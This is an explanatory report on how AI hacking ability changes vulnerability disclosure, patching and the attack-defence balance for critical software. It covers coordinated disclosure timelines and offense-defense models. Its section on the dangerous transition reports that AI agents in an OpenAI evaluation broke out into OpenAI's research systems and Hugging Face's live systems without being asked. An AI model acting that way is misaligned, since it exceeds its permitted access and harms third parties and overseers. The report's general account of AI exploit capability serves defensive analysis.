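# Defending critical software while AI hacking ability spreads: the risks of the transition and who must coordinate

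## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to break into a system, steal data or stop the system working. Every large program has some. For most of the history of computing, finding a serious flaw and working out how to use it took rare skill and a lot of time, which protected a lot of bad code. AI models have now greatly reduced the skill and time needed for both, for attackers and defenders alike. How much harm follows depends on what happens between the day someone finds a flaw and the day someone fixes the last machine that has it.

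### The life of one flaw

In this invented example, Fernzip is a library, meaning ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. It unpacks compressed files. In 2011 a volunteer adds support for a new file format and leaves out one check. Ordinary files never need the check, so nobody notices. Meanwhile, Fernzip spreads into email servers, office programs and the systems hospitals use to receive scans. Anyone can take control of one of these systems by sending it a file designed to exploit the missing check.

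Flaws can survive for years, even in heavily tested code. FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video, had a flaw for 16 years in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, gave this example in its April 2026 announcement of *Project Glasswing*, its programme for securing critical software.

While Fernzip's developers are unaware of the mistake, it is a zero-day, a flaw with no fix because nobody who could write one knows about it. A criminal who finds it first still needs an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses the vulnerability to break in. Attempts to develop one can fail. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

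In the example, a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first, on 2 March, and writes privately to Fernzip's maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who review and release changes to an open-source project. This begins coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, repair, public announcement and deployment.

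Most people in the field use "triage" to mean validation and prioritisation together. The maintainers check whether the reported flaw is real, how severe it is and whether they already know about it. Severity is usually scored from 0 to 10, where 7 and above is high and 9 and above is critical. These ratings are judgements, and people disagree about them. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software can show three ratings for a single flaw: the model's own, an outside security firm's and the maintainer's (Anthropic, 2026).

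Fernzip's maintainers confirm the report and write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. They and the researcher keep the vulnerability secret until the patch is released. This period is called the embargo, and it can end early if someone leaks the vulnerability or an outsider finds it independently. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely the longer the embargo lasts and the more parties know.

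On 22 March, day 20, the maintainers publish the patch along with an advisory, a notice that describes the problem and names the repaired version. The flaw is now an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known but not yet fixed on every system. Two days later attackers have a working exploit. The hospital has never heard of Fernzip, which came inside an imaging system it bought from a supplier. The supplier tests the new version and ships its own update on 1 May, and the hospital installs it on 16 May. By then, attackers have been able to exploit the flaw for 53 days. Willis (2025) of Google's Project Zero pointed out that a patch released to a supplier does not protect end users until they install it.

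At some point in the process, the flaw also gets a CVE number, such as CVE-2026-114938. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each flaw one name, so that a supplier in Osaka and a hospital in Leeds know they are discussing the same flaw. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the non-profit MITRE has maintained the list since 1999 with US government sponsorship, and shares the job of assigning numbers with authorised software firms and research groups around the world. Assigning a number does not fix the flaw. A count of CVEs also misses some flaws, because some maintainers release a fix without publishing a notice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, of flaws that attackers have used.

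### Reading a flaw off its patch

Fernzip's attackers needed only two days because they could find the flaw by studying the patch. A patch has to change the code that contains the mistake, so anyone can compare the old and new versions and look for the reason for the change. With open-source software, both versions are public. With a commercial product, the attacker usually has only the finished program to compare, which is slower, but skilled people have done it for years.

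Leaving the word "security" out of the release notes does little to hide a flaw. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, considers publishing a source-code patch usually equivalent to announcing the flaw, even when the developers have not marked the patch as a security fix.

AI has mostly changed the speed of this process. Project Zero's Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argued that defenders should now assume no delay between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes, calling this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave. The remaining danger is what she calls the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation by a user. Maintainers can't avoid opening this gap, because withholding a patch leaves everyone vulnerable to whoever finds the flaw next. Releasing it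 protects users who install it promptly but exposes those who don't.

### The 90-day convention

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let the maker of the software decide how long a flaw stayed secret. Google's Project Zero team recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore began setting a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish the flaw whether or not a fix existed. Of the 2,131 flaws it had handled this way by July 2025, it published 95 without a patch.

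The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's longstanding convention, under which finders publish a flaw's details after 90 days or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it before the technical details come out. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 30 days after a patch, as Project Zero did until recently. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline; the company normally waits for the developer's consent, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks and developers who do not respond.

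One objection to deadlines is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps criminals. Project Zero has traditionally replied that a report usually covers only one part of a full attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found a different flaw. That argument depended on exploits being hard to write, so it seems weaker now that models can do much of the work.

Even so, two of the most active finders responded to AI in November 2026 by shortening their deadlines. They argue that secrecy now gives less protection, because if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. Anthropic reports in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that such rediscovery is already becoming more common, and it also expects models to speed up the fixing. The table applies the old and new rules to Fernzip, counting from the day of the report.

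| Rule | Details published if a patch comes on day 20 | Details published if no patch comes |
|---|---|---|
| The convention, which Anthropic follows for reports made up to the end of 2026 | about day 65 | day 90 |
| Project Zero until November 2026, and Trail of Bits | day 50 | day 90 |
| Silvanovich's new rule for Project Zero, in force now | day 90 | day 90 |
| The same rule from 2 February 2027 | day 60 | day 60 |
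| The same rule from 3 January 2028 | day 30 | day 30 |
| Anthropic from 1 January 2027, high and critical flaws | day 50 | day 30 |
| Anthropic from 1 January 2027, other flaws | day 50 | day 45 |

Under the new rule in Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, if a developer ships a patch on day 90, Project Zero publishes the details of the flaw the same day. Silvanovich argues that attackers can get those details from the patch, so withholding them for another month mainly gives users a false sense of safety. She still chose to shorten the deadline in steps, because developers warned that a sudden cut would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while firms were still learning to work faster.

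Anthropic has kept a 30-day wait after a patch and is more flexible. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, developers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and the company will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, which includes much critical infrastructure. Both organisations shorten the deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

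### Shared code beneath banks, hospitals and power grids

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would harm many people, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and the shared software they run on. Much of that software is open source, meaning its developers publish the code and let anyone use or change it, usually for free. A firm building a banking app or a patient monitor therefore has little reason to write its own encryption or database, and uses components that already work. Those components often contain others, so after a few layers nobody at a bank could list from memory all the software it runs.

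The Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system, runs most of the world's servers. The encryption library wolfSSL is in billions of devices. Anthropic's dashboard of repaired and pending flaws covers DHIS2, which health ministries use to collect data from clinics, and open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange readings and commands. Few patients or electricity customers will hear of these two projects, and a hospital or utility may depend on such a project without having a contract with the people who maintain it.

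One mistake in shared code can turn up in thousands of products at once. In November 2026, Cisco, Red Hat, Elastic and Siemens were working out how their products were affected by a flaw in widely used open-source Java code, nicknamed Java4Shell. In *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, Kovacs (2026) reported that security firms were already seeing attempts to exploit it, though nobody had confirmed a successful attack. Makers of network equipment and industrial controls had the same problem in the same week because they used the same code.

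Sharing also helps defenders, since a single patch to Fernzip can be used to repair every product that contains it. But each supplier must then pick up the patch, test it and pass it on. This reliance on shared components is why people in the field call the components themselves infrastructure, and why Anthropic began its own search with more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet.

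### Who can do what

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it said that AI developers, other software companies, security researchers, open-source maintainers and governments all have essential roles. Operators, the organisations that run systems such as hospital networks and power stations, belong on that list too, because usually only they can install anything on their machines.

AI developers decide who may use a new model and what it will refuse to do, at least until they publish its parameters. They can also search for flaws on a scale that no human team could match, but they can't change other people's software. The firm that sells a commercial product controls changes to it, because the firm has the source code and the channel through which updates reach customers. For Fernzip, the maintainers have that control. Anyone can write a patch, since the code is public, but suppliers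 will generally wait for the official version, which only a maintainer can release. A bank can assign its own staff to fix a flaw in its own code, while Fernzip may depend on one person who also has a day job.

Independent researchers find flaws that the seller has missed or doesn't want to discuss, and they can pressure the seller by threatening to publish them. They also check findings from other people and from AI models. When a developer doesn't respond, or when a flaw affects dozens of firms, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help the parties communicate.

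Besides patching a vulnerable machine, operators can disconnect it, restrict who can reach it, or watch it more closely. These measures matter most where an update means stopping equipment that people depend on. A hospital can't casually restart its patient monitors, and a grid operator may have to wait for planned maintenance.

Of these groups, only governments can compel the others by law. They also fund some of the shared resources, including the CVE list, and their intelligence services may know about attacks that private firms have not seen. But states also run some of the most capable hacking operations, so an agency that finds a zero-day has a reason to keep it secret.

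### April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find software flaws and write exploits for them largely unaided. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues reported that it found almost all of them with no human help after an initial instruction, and that engineers without security training had asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit by morning. One flaw it found, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let anyone crash a machine remotely. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, though the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws it named. Anthropic held the model back from general release and offered it to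 about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, expecting other developers to have similar models soon.

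## The case that defenders win after a dangerous transition

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues at the company wrote that they expect powerful language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They also expect the world's software to end up safer than before, in large part through code that the models write, but they expect the period before then to be "fraught". OpenAI has since argued much the same under the name "defender's window". Both companies sell AI to defenders, so neither is neutral. But anyone can check much of the reasoning, and two academics worked out a version of it in 2019.

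### What defenders can do that attackers can't

Defenders' most important advantage is timing, because a developer can run a model over new code before releasing it, while nobody depends on it yet. A mistake caught then never becomes a zero-day, and no hospital has to wait for a supplier's update. The volunteer who left a check out of Fernzip in 2011 could have added it in a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues base their long-run hopes largely on this, expecting defenders to use models to "fix bugs before new code ever ships". A thousand runs of Mythos Preview over OpenBSD cost Anthropic under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. That is cheap by the standards of security work and modest for a software company, but most volunteers could not afford it.

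Defenders also have better access to their own systems. In *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI says defenders have a structural advantage because they can give AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) direct access to their own code. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, gives a small example in *The Defender's Window*. He asked one of the company's products to check the security of his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, many of them probably harmless alone, and over the next hour it fixed them, partly by changing settings in the control panel of a company that serves the site. An outsider with the same model might have found some of the problems, but only the owner could give it access to the control panel.

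Defenders' permission to change software seems a more durable advantage than their access to its source code. Source access gives them no advantage in open-source software, because attackers can read the same files. It may not give them much for long in commercial software either. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier expects that models will soon be good enough to find flaws in a shipped product without its source.

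Schneier's own argument for defenders is that a patch denies a flaw to attackers for good, and that one defender's discovery can protect everybody who uses the software. An exploit loses value as the patch spreads, so attackers have to keep finding new ones. But Schneier also points out that shared code helps attackers in a similar way, because a single flaw can expose everyone who uses the code. Attackers can exploit that flaw without anyone's cooperation, whereas fixing it often takes agreement among all the firms involved.

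### What happened with fuzzers

Carlini and colleagues also argue from the history of fuzzers, which are programs that feed another program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. When researchers first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, and Carlini and colleagues think language models will eventually become one too.

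Defenders have a strong record of finding and fixing flaws with automated tools. Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, in 2016. By its own count, quoted in the Dangerous Errors blog post *Towards Identifying the Economics and Efficiency of Fuzzers vs. Agents*, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025. In the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used fuzzer AFL, guessed that automated tools account for 80 or 90% of the flaws that people find and fix in web browsers.

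A tool that helps attackers can still end up helping defenders more, though with fuzzing this took money and years. SecurityWeek reported in *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations* that Google began offering contributors between $1,000 and $20,000 for connecting a project to OSS-Fuzz. Zalewski recalled that engineers often had to connect projects themselves, then bring each project a repeatable crash in whatever form its developers preferred. He doubts that a language model can take over dealing with developers.

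Fuzzing also missed many flaws, including the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. In 2024 Google's team found 26 more by using a language model to help OSS-Fuzz, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One of them had been in OpenSSL, the encryption library that most secure websites rely on, for two decades. A tool can therefore help defenders more than attackers and still leave many flaws in place.

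The comparison with fuzzers is weakest on exploits. A fuzzer helps with only the first part of an attack. It produces a crash, but someone still has to work out whether the crash is a vulnerability, and an attacker has to build an exploit from it. Mythos Preview can do those steps as well. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's greatest worry from its internal tests was the model's ability to turn flaws into the pieces of an attack and then join those pieces into a complete one.

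This difference appeared very quickly. In March 2026 Anthropic was still describing its best public model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. The test setup left out some of the browser's defences, so these weren't complete attacks on Firefox users. The comparison with fuzzers would have looked much stronger in March than it did in April.

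Zalewski still sees a basic symmetry, since a browser maker can run any flaw-finding tool that an attacker can, at the same scale or a larger one. He doesn't extend this to all of security. A convincing fake email to an executive, for example, is much easier to write than to detect reliably, even with AI on both sides. One of the podcast's hosts also pointed out that attackers and defenders use the same tool for different jobs. A software team has to run it on every change, fix what it finds and stop the same mistake from coming back, while a seller of exploits can run it for a few months, sell from the backlog of flaws and then run it again. The fuzzing precedent makes it believable that defenders will eventually win, but it's a poor guide to how long that will take or how much damage will come first.

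### Why the years in between are dangerous

Attackers can exploit mistakes made long ago. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and decades of code written without such a tool are still running. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the US government's vulnerability database had recorded 45,207 flaws between January and late July, nearly as many as in all of 2025, itself a record year. Oracle's July update alone fixed 1,449. These numbers could rise even while software was getting safer, because they count only the flaws that have been found. But each fix that developers release also opens a new patch gap.

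Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Some of that delay came from Anthropic, which had people check the most severe reports before sending them to avoid overwhelming maintainers. Installing the fixes takes longer still, and attackers no longer need much time to exploit a known flaw. The model wrote exploits for known flaws without human help, starting from only a CVE number and the public record of the code change. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost under $2,000, while a skilled researcher would once have needed days or weeks.

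OpenAI ran into the installation problem within its own company. It put more than 250 people on an internal security drive covering over 100 service areas, and its coding agent wrote all the fixes. The teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Follow-up checks then showed that some patches engineers had accepted into the code were not running on OpenAI's machines. The problem is much harder for a hospital with a bought-in imaging system than for OpenAI, which controls its code and machines and has some of the best models in the world.

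The remaining danger is that attackers will get similar models. Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also make a model better at patching. If that's right, any developer that builds a good enough programming model should expect it to be good at hacking too. That includes developers who publish their models for anyone to run.

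OpenAI restricts its strongest cyber models to vetted defenders, while many attackers use open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI's "window" is the time during which defenders have a level of ability that these attackers lack. By Brockman's account, it's short, since several companies have released open-weight models with cyber abilities only a few months behind the best.

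Brockman's main evidence of what comes next is an accident involving OpenAI's own models. During an evaluation, a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and then into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet. Brockman expects ordinary attackers to be able to do the same within months, and concedes that OpenAI had underestimated its models. The leaked logins are also a problem for the optimistic forecast, because patching software would not have removed them.

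Carlini and colleagues think attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if the leading labs release such models carelessly, and they expect trouble even if the labs are careful.

### More searching helps attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) offers an explanation of how one technology could help attackers for some years and then help defenders, even though both sides have it throughout. It examines how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides increase their investment together, and one of its two main cases is the search for zero-days.

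Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker searches hard enough to find *A* of them on average, and the defenders hard enough to find *D*. Both sides search at random and independently, and neither can find more than *N*. The attacker gets a zero-day each time it finds a flaw that the defenders have missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

This is the attacker's finds multiplied by the share of flaws that the defenders missed. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the results are:

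| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker gets, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

While both sides are finding few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the attacker keeps finding ones the defenders already know about. If the defenders find every flaw, the attacker gains nothing, however hard it searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare it to building a wall along a border, where half a wall is worth far less than half as much as a complete one because the enemy can walk through the gap.

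Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both attackers and defenders. On this account, AI moves both sides down the table, and the transition period is the stretch around the middle. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued, more pessimistically, that defenders gain little from hunting for flaws, since an attacker was unlikely to have found the same ones. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, his conclusion holds when both sides search very little but not when they search a lot. Anthropic has reported that separate searchers now find the same flaws more often. This is some evidence of movement down the table, though it comes from one company and doesn't show how far the movement has gone.

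Overlap could also grow if attackers and defenders use similar models, because they would then probably find similar flaws rather than search independently, as the formula assumes. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that the extra overlap would favour defenders, possibly by enough to cancel the attackers' early gain. They therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, a more cautious forecast than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

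Garfinkel and Dafoe make two simplifications that matter a lot here. They count a flaw as closed as soon as a defender discovers it. Their formula would therefore leave out the hospital's 53 days of exposure in the Fernzip example, which came after the discovery. They also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the period. They were aware of what this left out, and concluded only that defence clearly wins in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

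### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model can include both repair and new flaws. All its numbers are invented and serve only to show how the quantities affect each other.

In a hypothetical example, a piece of software contains 1,000 flaws. Each year, programmers add 100 new flaws and defenders remove 10% of the existing ones, so the total stays at 1,000. A flaw counts as removed only when the patch is installed everywhere. Attackers exploit 1% of the flaws each year, which results in 10 attacks.

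After AI arrives, attackers exploit 10% of the stock a year and defenders remove 50%. Attacks immediately jump from 10 to 100 a year, because all 1,000 old flaws are still there. The stock then shrinks until it reaches 200 flaws, when the 50% removed each year equals the 100 new ones added. Attackers exploit 10% of those 200, so attacks settle at 20 a year. That is twice as many as before AI, even though the stock is four-fifths smaller.

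In a better version, AI also helps programmers make fewer mistakes, and new flaws fall from 100 a year to 20. The stock of flaws then falls to 40, and attacks settle at 4 a year, below the original 10. The table shows both versions, assuming that flaws appear and disappear continuously through the year.

| Time since AI arrived | Attacks a year, with 100 new flaws a year | Attacks a year, with 20 new flaws a year |
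|---|---|---|
| Just before | 10 | 10 |
| Just after | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 69 | 62 |
| 2 years | 49 | 39 |
| 5 years | 27 | 12 |
| 10 years | 21 | 5 |
| Long run | 20 | 4 |

Even in the better version, attacks take about 5.5 years to drop below the old level of 10 a year. About 200 attacks happen in that time, compared with 55 without AI. Later, there are only about 6 fewer attacks a year than there would have been without AI, so the running total stays higher for 32 years. Someone could accept the whole optimistic argument about the long run and still think the harm during the transition far outweighs the later benefit, particularly if many of the early attacks hit hospitals.

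A head start for defenders lowers the peak in attacks. If defenders in the better version get AI six months before attackers do, they use the time to shrink the stock, and attacks peak at 79 a year instead of 100. With a two-year head start, the peak is 39. The long-run level stays at 4 a year regardless of the head start.

That long-run level follows a short formula:

attacks a year = new flaws a year × exploitation rate ÷ removal rate

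In the first version, attacks doubled because exploitation rose tenfold and removal only fivefold. Removal would also have had to rise tenfold to bring attacks back to 10 a year. If removal can't keep pace with exploitation, the number of new flaws has to fall enough to make up the difference. At the rates used here, it would have to fall below 50 a year, half the original number.

Real flaws differ, which could push the result in either direction. Both sides probably find the easy ones first, so the exploitation rate might fall as the stock shrinks, making attacks drop faster than in the table. But some devices never receive updates, and their flaws would stay in the stock indefinitely. The sudden jump is also an assumption, though people in the field have predicted one. Shortly before the Mythos Preview announcement, Thomas Ptacek wrote in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that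 AI would change exploit development within months, and abruptly rather than gradually.

### Where new flaws come from

Faster repair alone is therefore not enough for the forecast to hold. In the invented example, it left attacks at double their old level. Much of the visible effort has nonetheless gone into faster repair. In *Daybreak* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced tools to move from discovering flaws to producing patches automatically.

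There are known ways to write software with fewer flaws. In *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, New York University summarises Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson's argument that automated patching won't be enough when an AI-powered attack can cost less than a dollar. They recommend programming languages that rule out common mistakes in handling memory, and formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program does what its specification requires. They also recommend sandboxing, which confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the system. Developers have mostly avoided these methods because rewriting old code is expensive and proofs take a lot of work.

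AI could change those costs. Brockman reports that OpenAI has begun training models to write secure code, and he expects the models' mathematical skill to make formal verification practical for software that people could never have verified by hand. Carlini and colleagues suggest using models to replace old systems faster. These are plans and early work, and neither company has shown that the number of new flaws is falling.

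The number of new flaws added each year might be rising. In April 2026 Schneier said that the software AI produces on demand was generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models wrote insecure code and the people asking for it often didn't understand security. He expected the models to improve, and thought reliably secure code would give defenders an enormous advantage. But AI also lets people produce far more software, so the total number of mistakes can rise even if the rate of mistakes falls. If new flaws in the invented example doubled to 200 a year, attacks would settle at 40 a year, four times the level before AI.

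## The views that attackers keep the advantage or that little changes

The forecast that defenders will win depends on defenders removing flaws about as fast as attackers learn to exploit them. Several researchers doubt this will happen. Others think there is no single answer to who will win, or that AI changes less about break-ins than the news suggests. Most of this work dates from 2025, before Mythos Preview, and some of its assumptions are now out of date.

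### Costs that favour the attacker

The oldest argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one way in, while defenders must close every one. *Scaling Intelligence*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, repeats this argument in discussing AI models such as Mythos Preview, but grants that they harden critical software faster than human teams could. The argument was just as true thirty years ago, so it can't show by itself that AI makes things worse. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, suggests three ways AI might do so.

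One argument that attackers will keep the advantage is based on cost. Withers accepts that automation has mostly helped defenders so far, because security tools were cheap to run. A company that owns a scanner can use it on ten thousand machines for little more than it costs to use it on ten. But the strongest AI models do better the longer they run, and every hour costs money. A defender therefore pays more as it has more to protect, while an attacker pays only to search the part it has chosen.

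If a hospital group runs 500 programs and searching each one costs $20,000, about what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, searching them all would cost $10 million. A criminal could spend $20,000 searching just one, probably the one that looked worst written.

But the hospital group doesn't have to pay for all this alone. If a thousand hospitals use the same program, its maker can search it once for $20 per hospital. The argument is therefore strongest for software and settings that only one organisation has. The cost of a given level of AI ability has also dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to Withers. However, the best models stay expensive, and a well-funded attacker will want to use them.

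Withers also worries that AI could shorten the time it takes to prepare an attack. A break-in can be over in minutes, but the most sophisticated operations need months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which may be why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI that did the whole job could let militaries launch such operations at short notice. It could also work inside a network without instructions from outside, which would remove a signal defenders often use to catch intruders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is more doubtful that AI would speed up attacks this much, because one slow step is enough to keep a whole campaign slow.

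In September 2025 Withers called an AI that could carry out an entire attack "speculative" and described the practical effects of AI on hacking as largely incremental. Neither description fits 2026, and Withers's worry about automation has become more pressing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview attacked a simulated company network. The AI completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network. OpenAI's agents later broke into the live systems of Hugging Face without being asked to.

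The third concern is that defensive tools must be more reliable than hacking tools. A criminal can get rich with a hacking tool that fails nine times in ten, but no hospital would accept a patching tool that crashed one machine in ten. Even careful firms release faulty updates. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Attackers can also try to make an automated defence harm its owner, for example by triggering it to lock out a hospital's staff. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises a similar worry about defensive agents, though it accepts that they may restore the balance between attack and defence in the long run. Lohn points out that failure also hurts attackers, because each failed attempt may reveal their tools and the machines they work from.

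Withers gives attackers' advantages more space in the report partly because the consequences would be so serious, but says the evidence for those advantages is "not necessarily" stronger.

### Organisations that nobody bothered to attack

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the usual debate is about the wrong defenders. Google can respond to a new threat by spending more, but most organisations can't or don't. Murphy and Stone call these organisations "trailing-edge". They run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

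Most of these organisations have nonetheless avoided disaster. Murphy and Stone argue that this is because attacks took skilled labour and there were far more weak targets than people able to attack them. In an invented example, an attack on a small clinic has a one-in-four chance of earning a $40,000 ransom, or $10,000 on average. Breaking in takes a criminal several weeks of work worth $50,000, so the attack would lose money. If AI cuts the cost of the break-in to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $9,500, and the clinic becomes worth attacking even though its security is no worse than before.

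Fear of arrest has also held attackers back. Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as the tools they reuse and the hours they work. Murphy and Stone expect AI-run attacks to leave fewer of these clues. Lohn thinks attackers could become either harder or easier to identify, since money still leaves a trail and AI could help investigators link attacks.

The WannaCry worm of 2017 shows how much damage late patching could do even before AI. It spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch. It caused over $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, while the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. Most of the cost of an attack like this falls on people who had no say in security spending.

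The credit agency Equifax had a security department. When the makers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in March 2017, Equifax warned its staff and began patching at once. But it missed one old application, and attackers got in through it in May. Equifax didn't notice until the end of July, by which time the attackers had taken the records of about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems.

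Murphy and Stone say that defensive AI might well have found the forgotten application, and they expect lagging organisations to benefit when their suppliers write better code. But a tool that monitors a whole company has to fit that company's mix of systems, which takes money and staff that these organisations lack. Waiting for the first attack is also a poor plan, because modernising old systems can take years, and after a wave of attacks everyone would be trying to hire the same few specialists. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the argument to countries that face better-equipped attackers but can't absorb AI defences.

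Some of the best evidence against these views comes from a study by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London. It compares flaws in the products of the large US firms that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with flaws in the products of Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

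However, attackers exploited about as many flaws as before, out of a much larger total. This is good evidence against the fear that disclosing more flaws gives attackers more to use. It is weaker evidence that defenders are winning, because the study covers a period when few attackers could have had a comparable model. Mosk also couldn't see whether customers installed the fixes. And the firms include Apple, Google and Microsoft, which are far from trailing-edge.

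Other companies may have benefited indirectly. Mosk found that independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' products. They had apparently moved to code that the model hadn't searched. A hospital's smaller suppliers could benefit from this shift if they have someone to deal with the reports.

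### Forty-four effects and no total

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that anyone can work out whether AI will favor attackers or defenders overall. Lohn collected nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims, gathered by three other scholars, about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. Lohn then asked how AI would affect each one and listed 44 effects, which point in different directions. "Advantage" can also mean several things, including cheaper attacks, greater damage and a stronger temptation to start a war, and AI could reduce one of these while increasing another. Four of the 44 effects show why the overall balance is so hard to work out.

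AI increases the number of attacks, but also the number of defences that an organisation can run. Defences needn't become ten times as good to offset a tenfold increase in attacks, as an invented example shows. An intruder has to pass five barriers, such as a password check and an alarm on unusual file transfers, and each stops half of all attempts, so about 3% get through. Someone who tries 10 times has a 27% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who tries 100 times has a 96% chance. Defenders could bring the figure for 100 attempts back down to 27% by improving each barrier so that it stops 68% of attempts. The example assumes that every barrier and attempt is independent, which favours the defender, because a real attacker who beats a barrier once can usually do it again.

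Defenders can often run a more capable AI inside their own network than an intruder can. A hospital can connect its defensive model to powerful computers and let it read every log. An intruder has to use a small model that won't attract attention, or send data out to a larger one and risk discovery. Lohn thinks this could help defenders considerably once a break-in is under way. But this advantage doesn't stop an attacker from studying open-source code at home on whatever computers they can afford.

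AI also replaces people, which makes some systems harder to recover after an attack. Staff may fall for a fake email, but a hacker can't take direct control of them as they could a machine. When an organisation automates their work, it may also remove the manual controls, and the remaining staff may forget how to use any that are left. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car with no steering wheel. A power station that no one can run by hand would also be hard to recover, even if AI had made the attack less likely.

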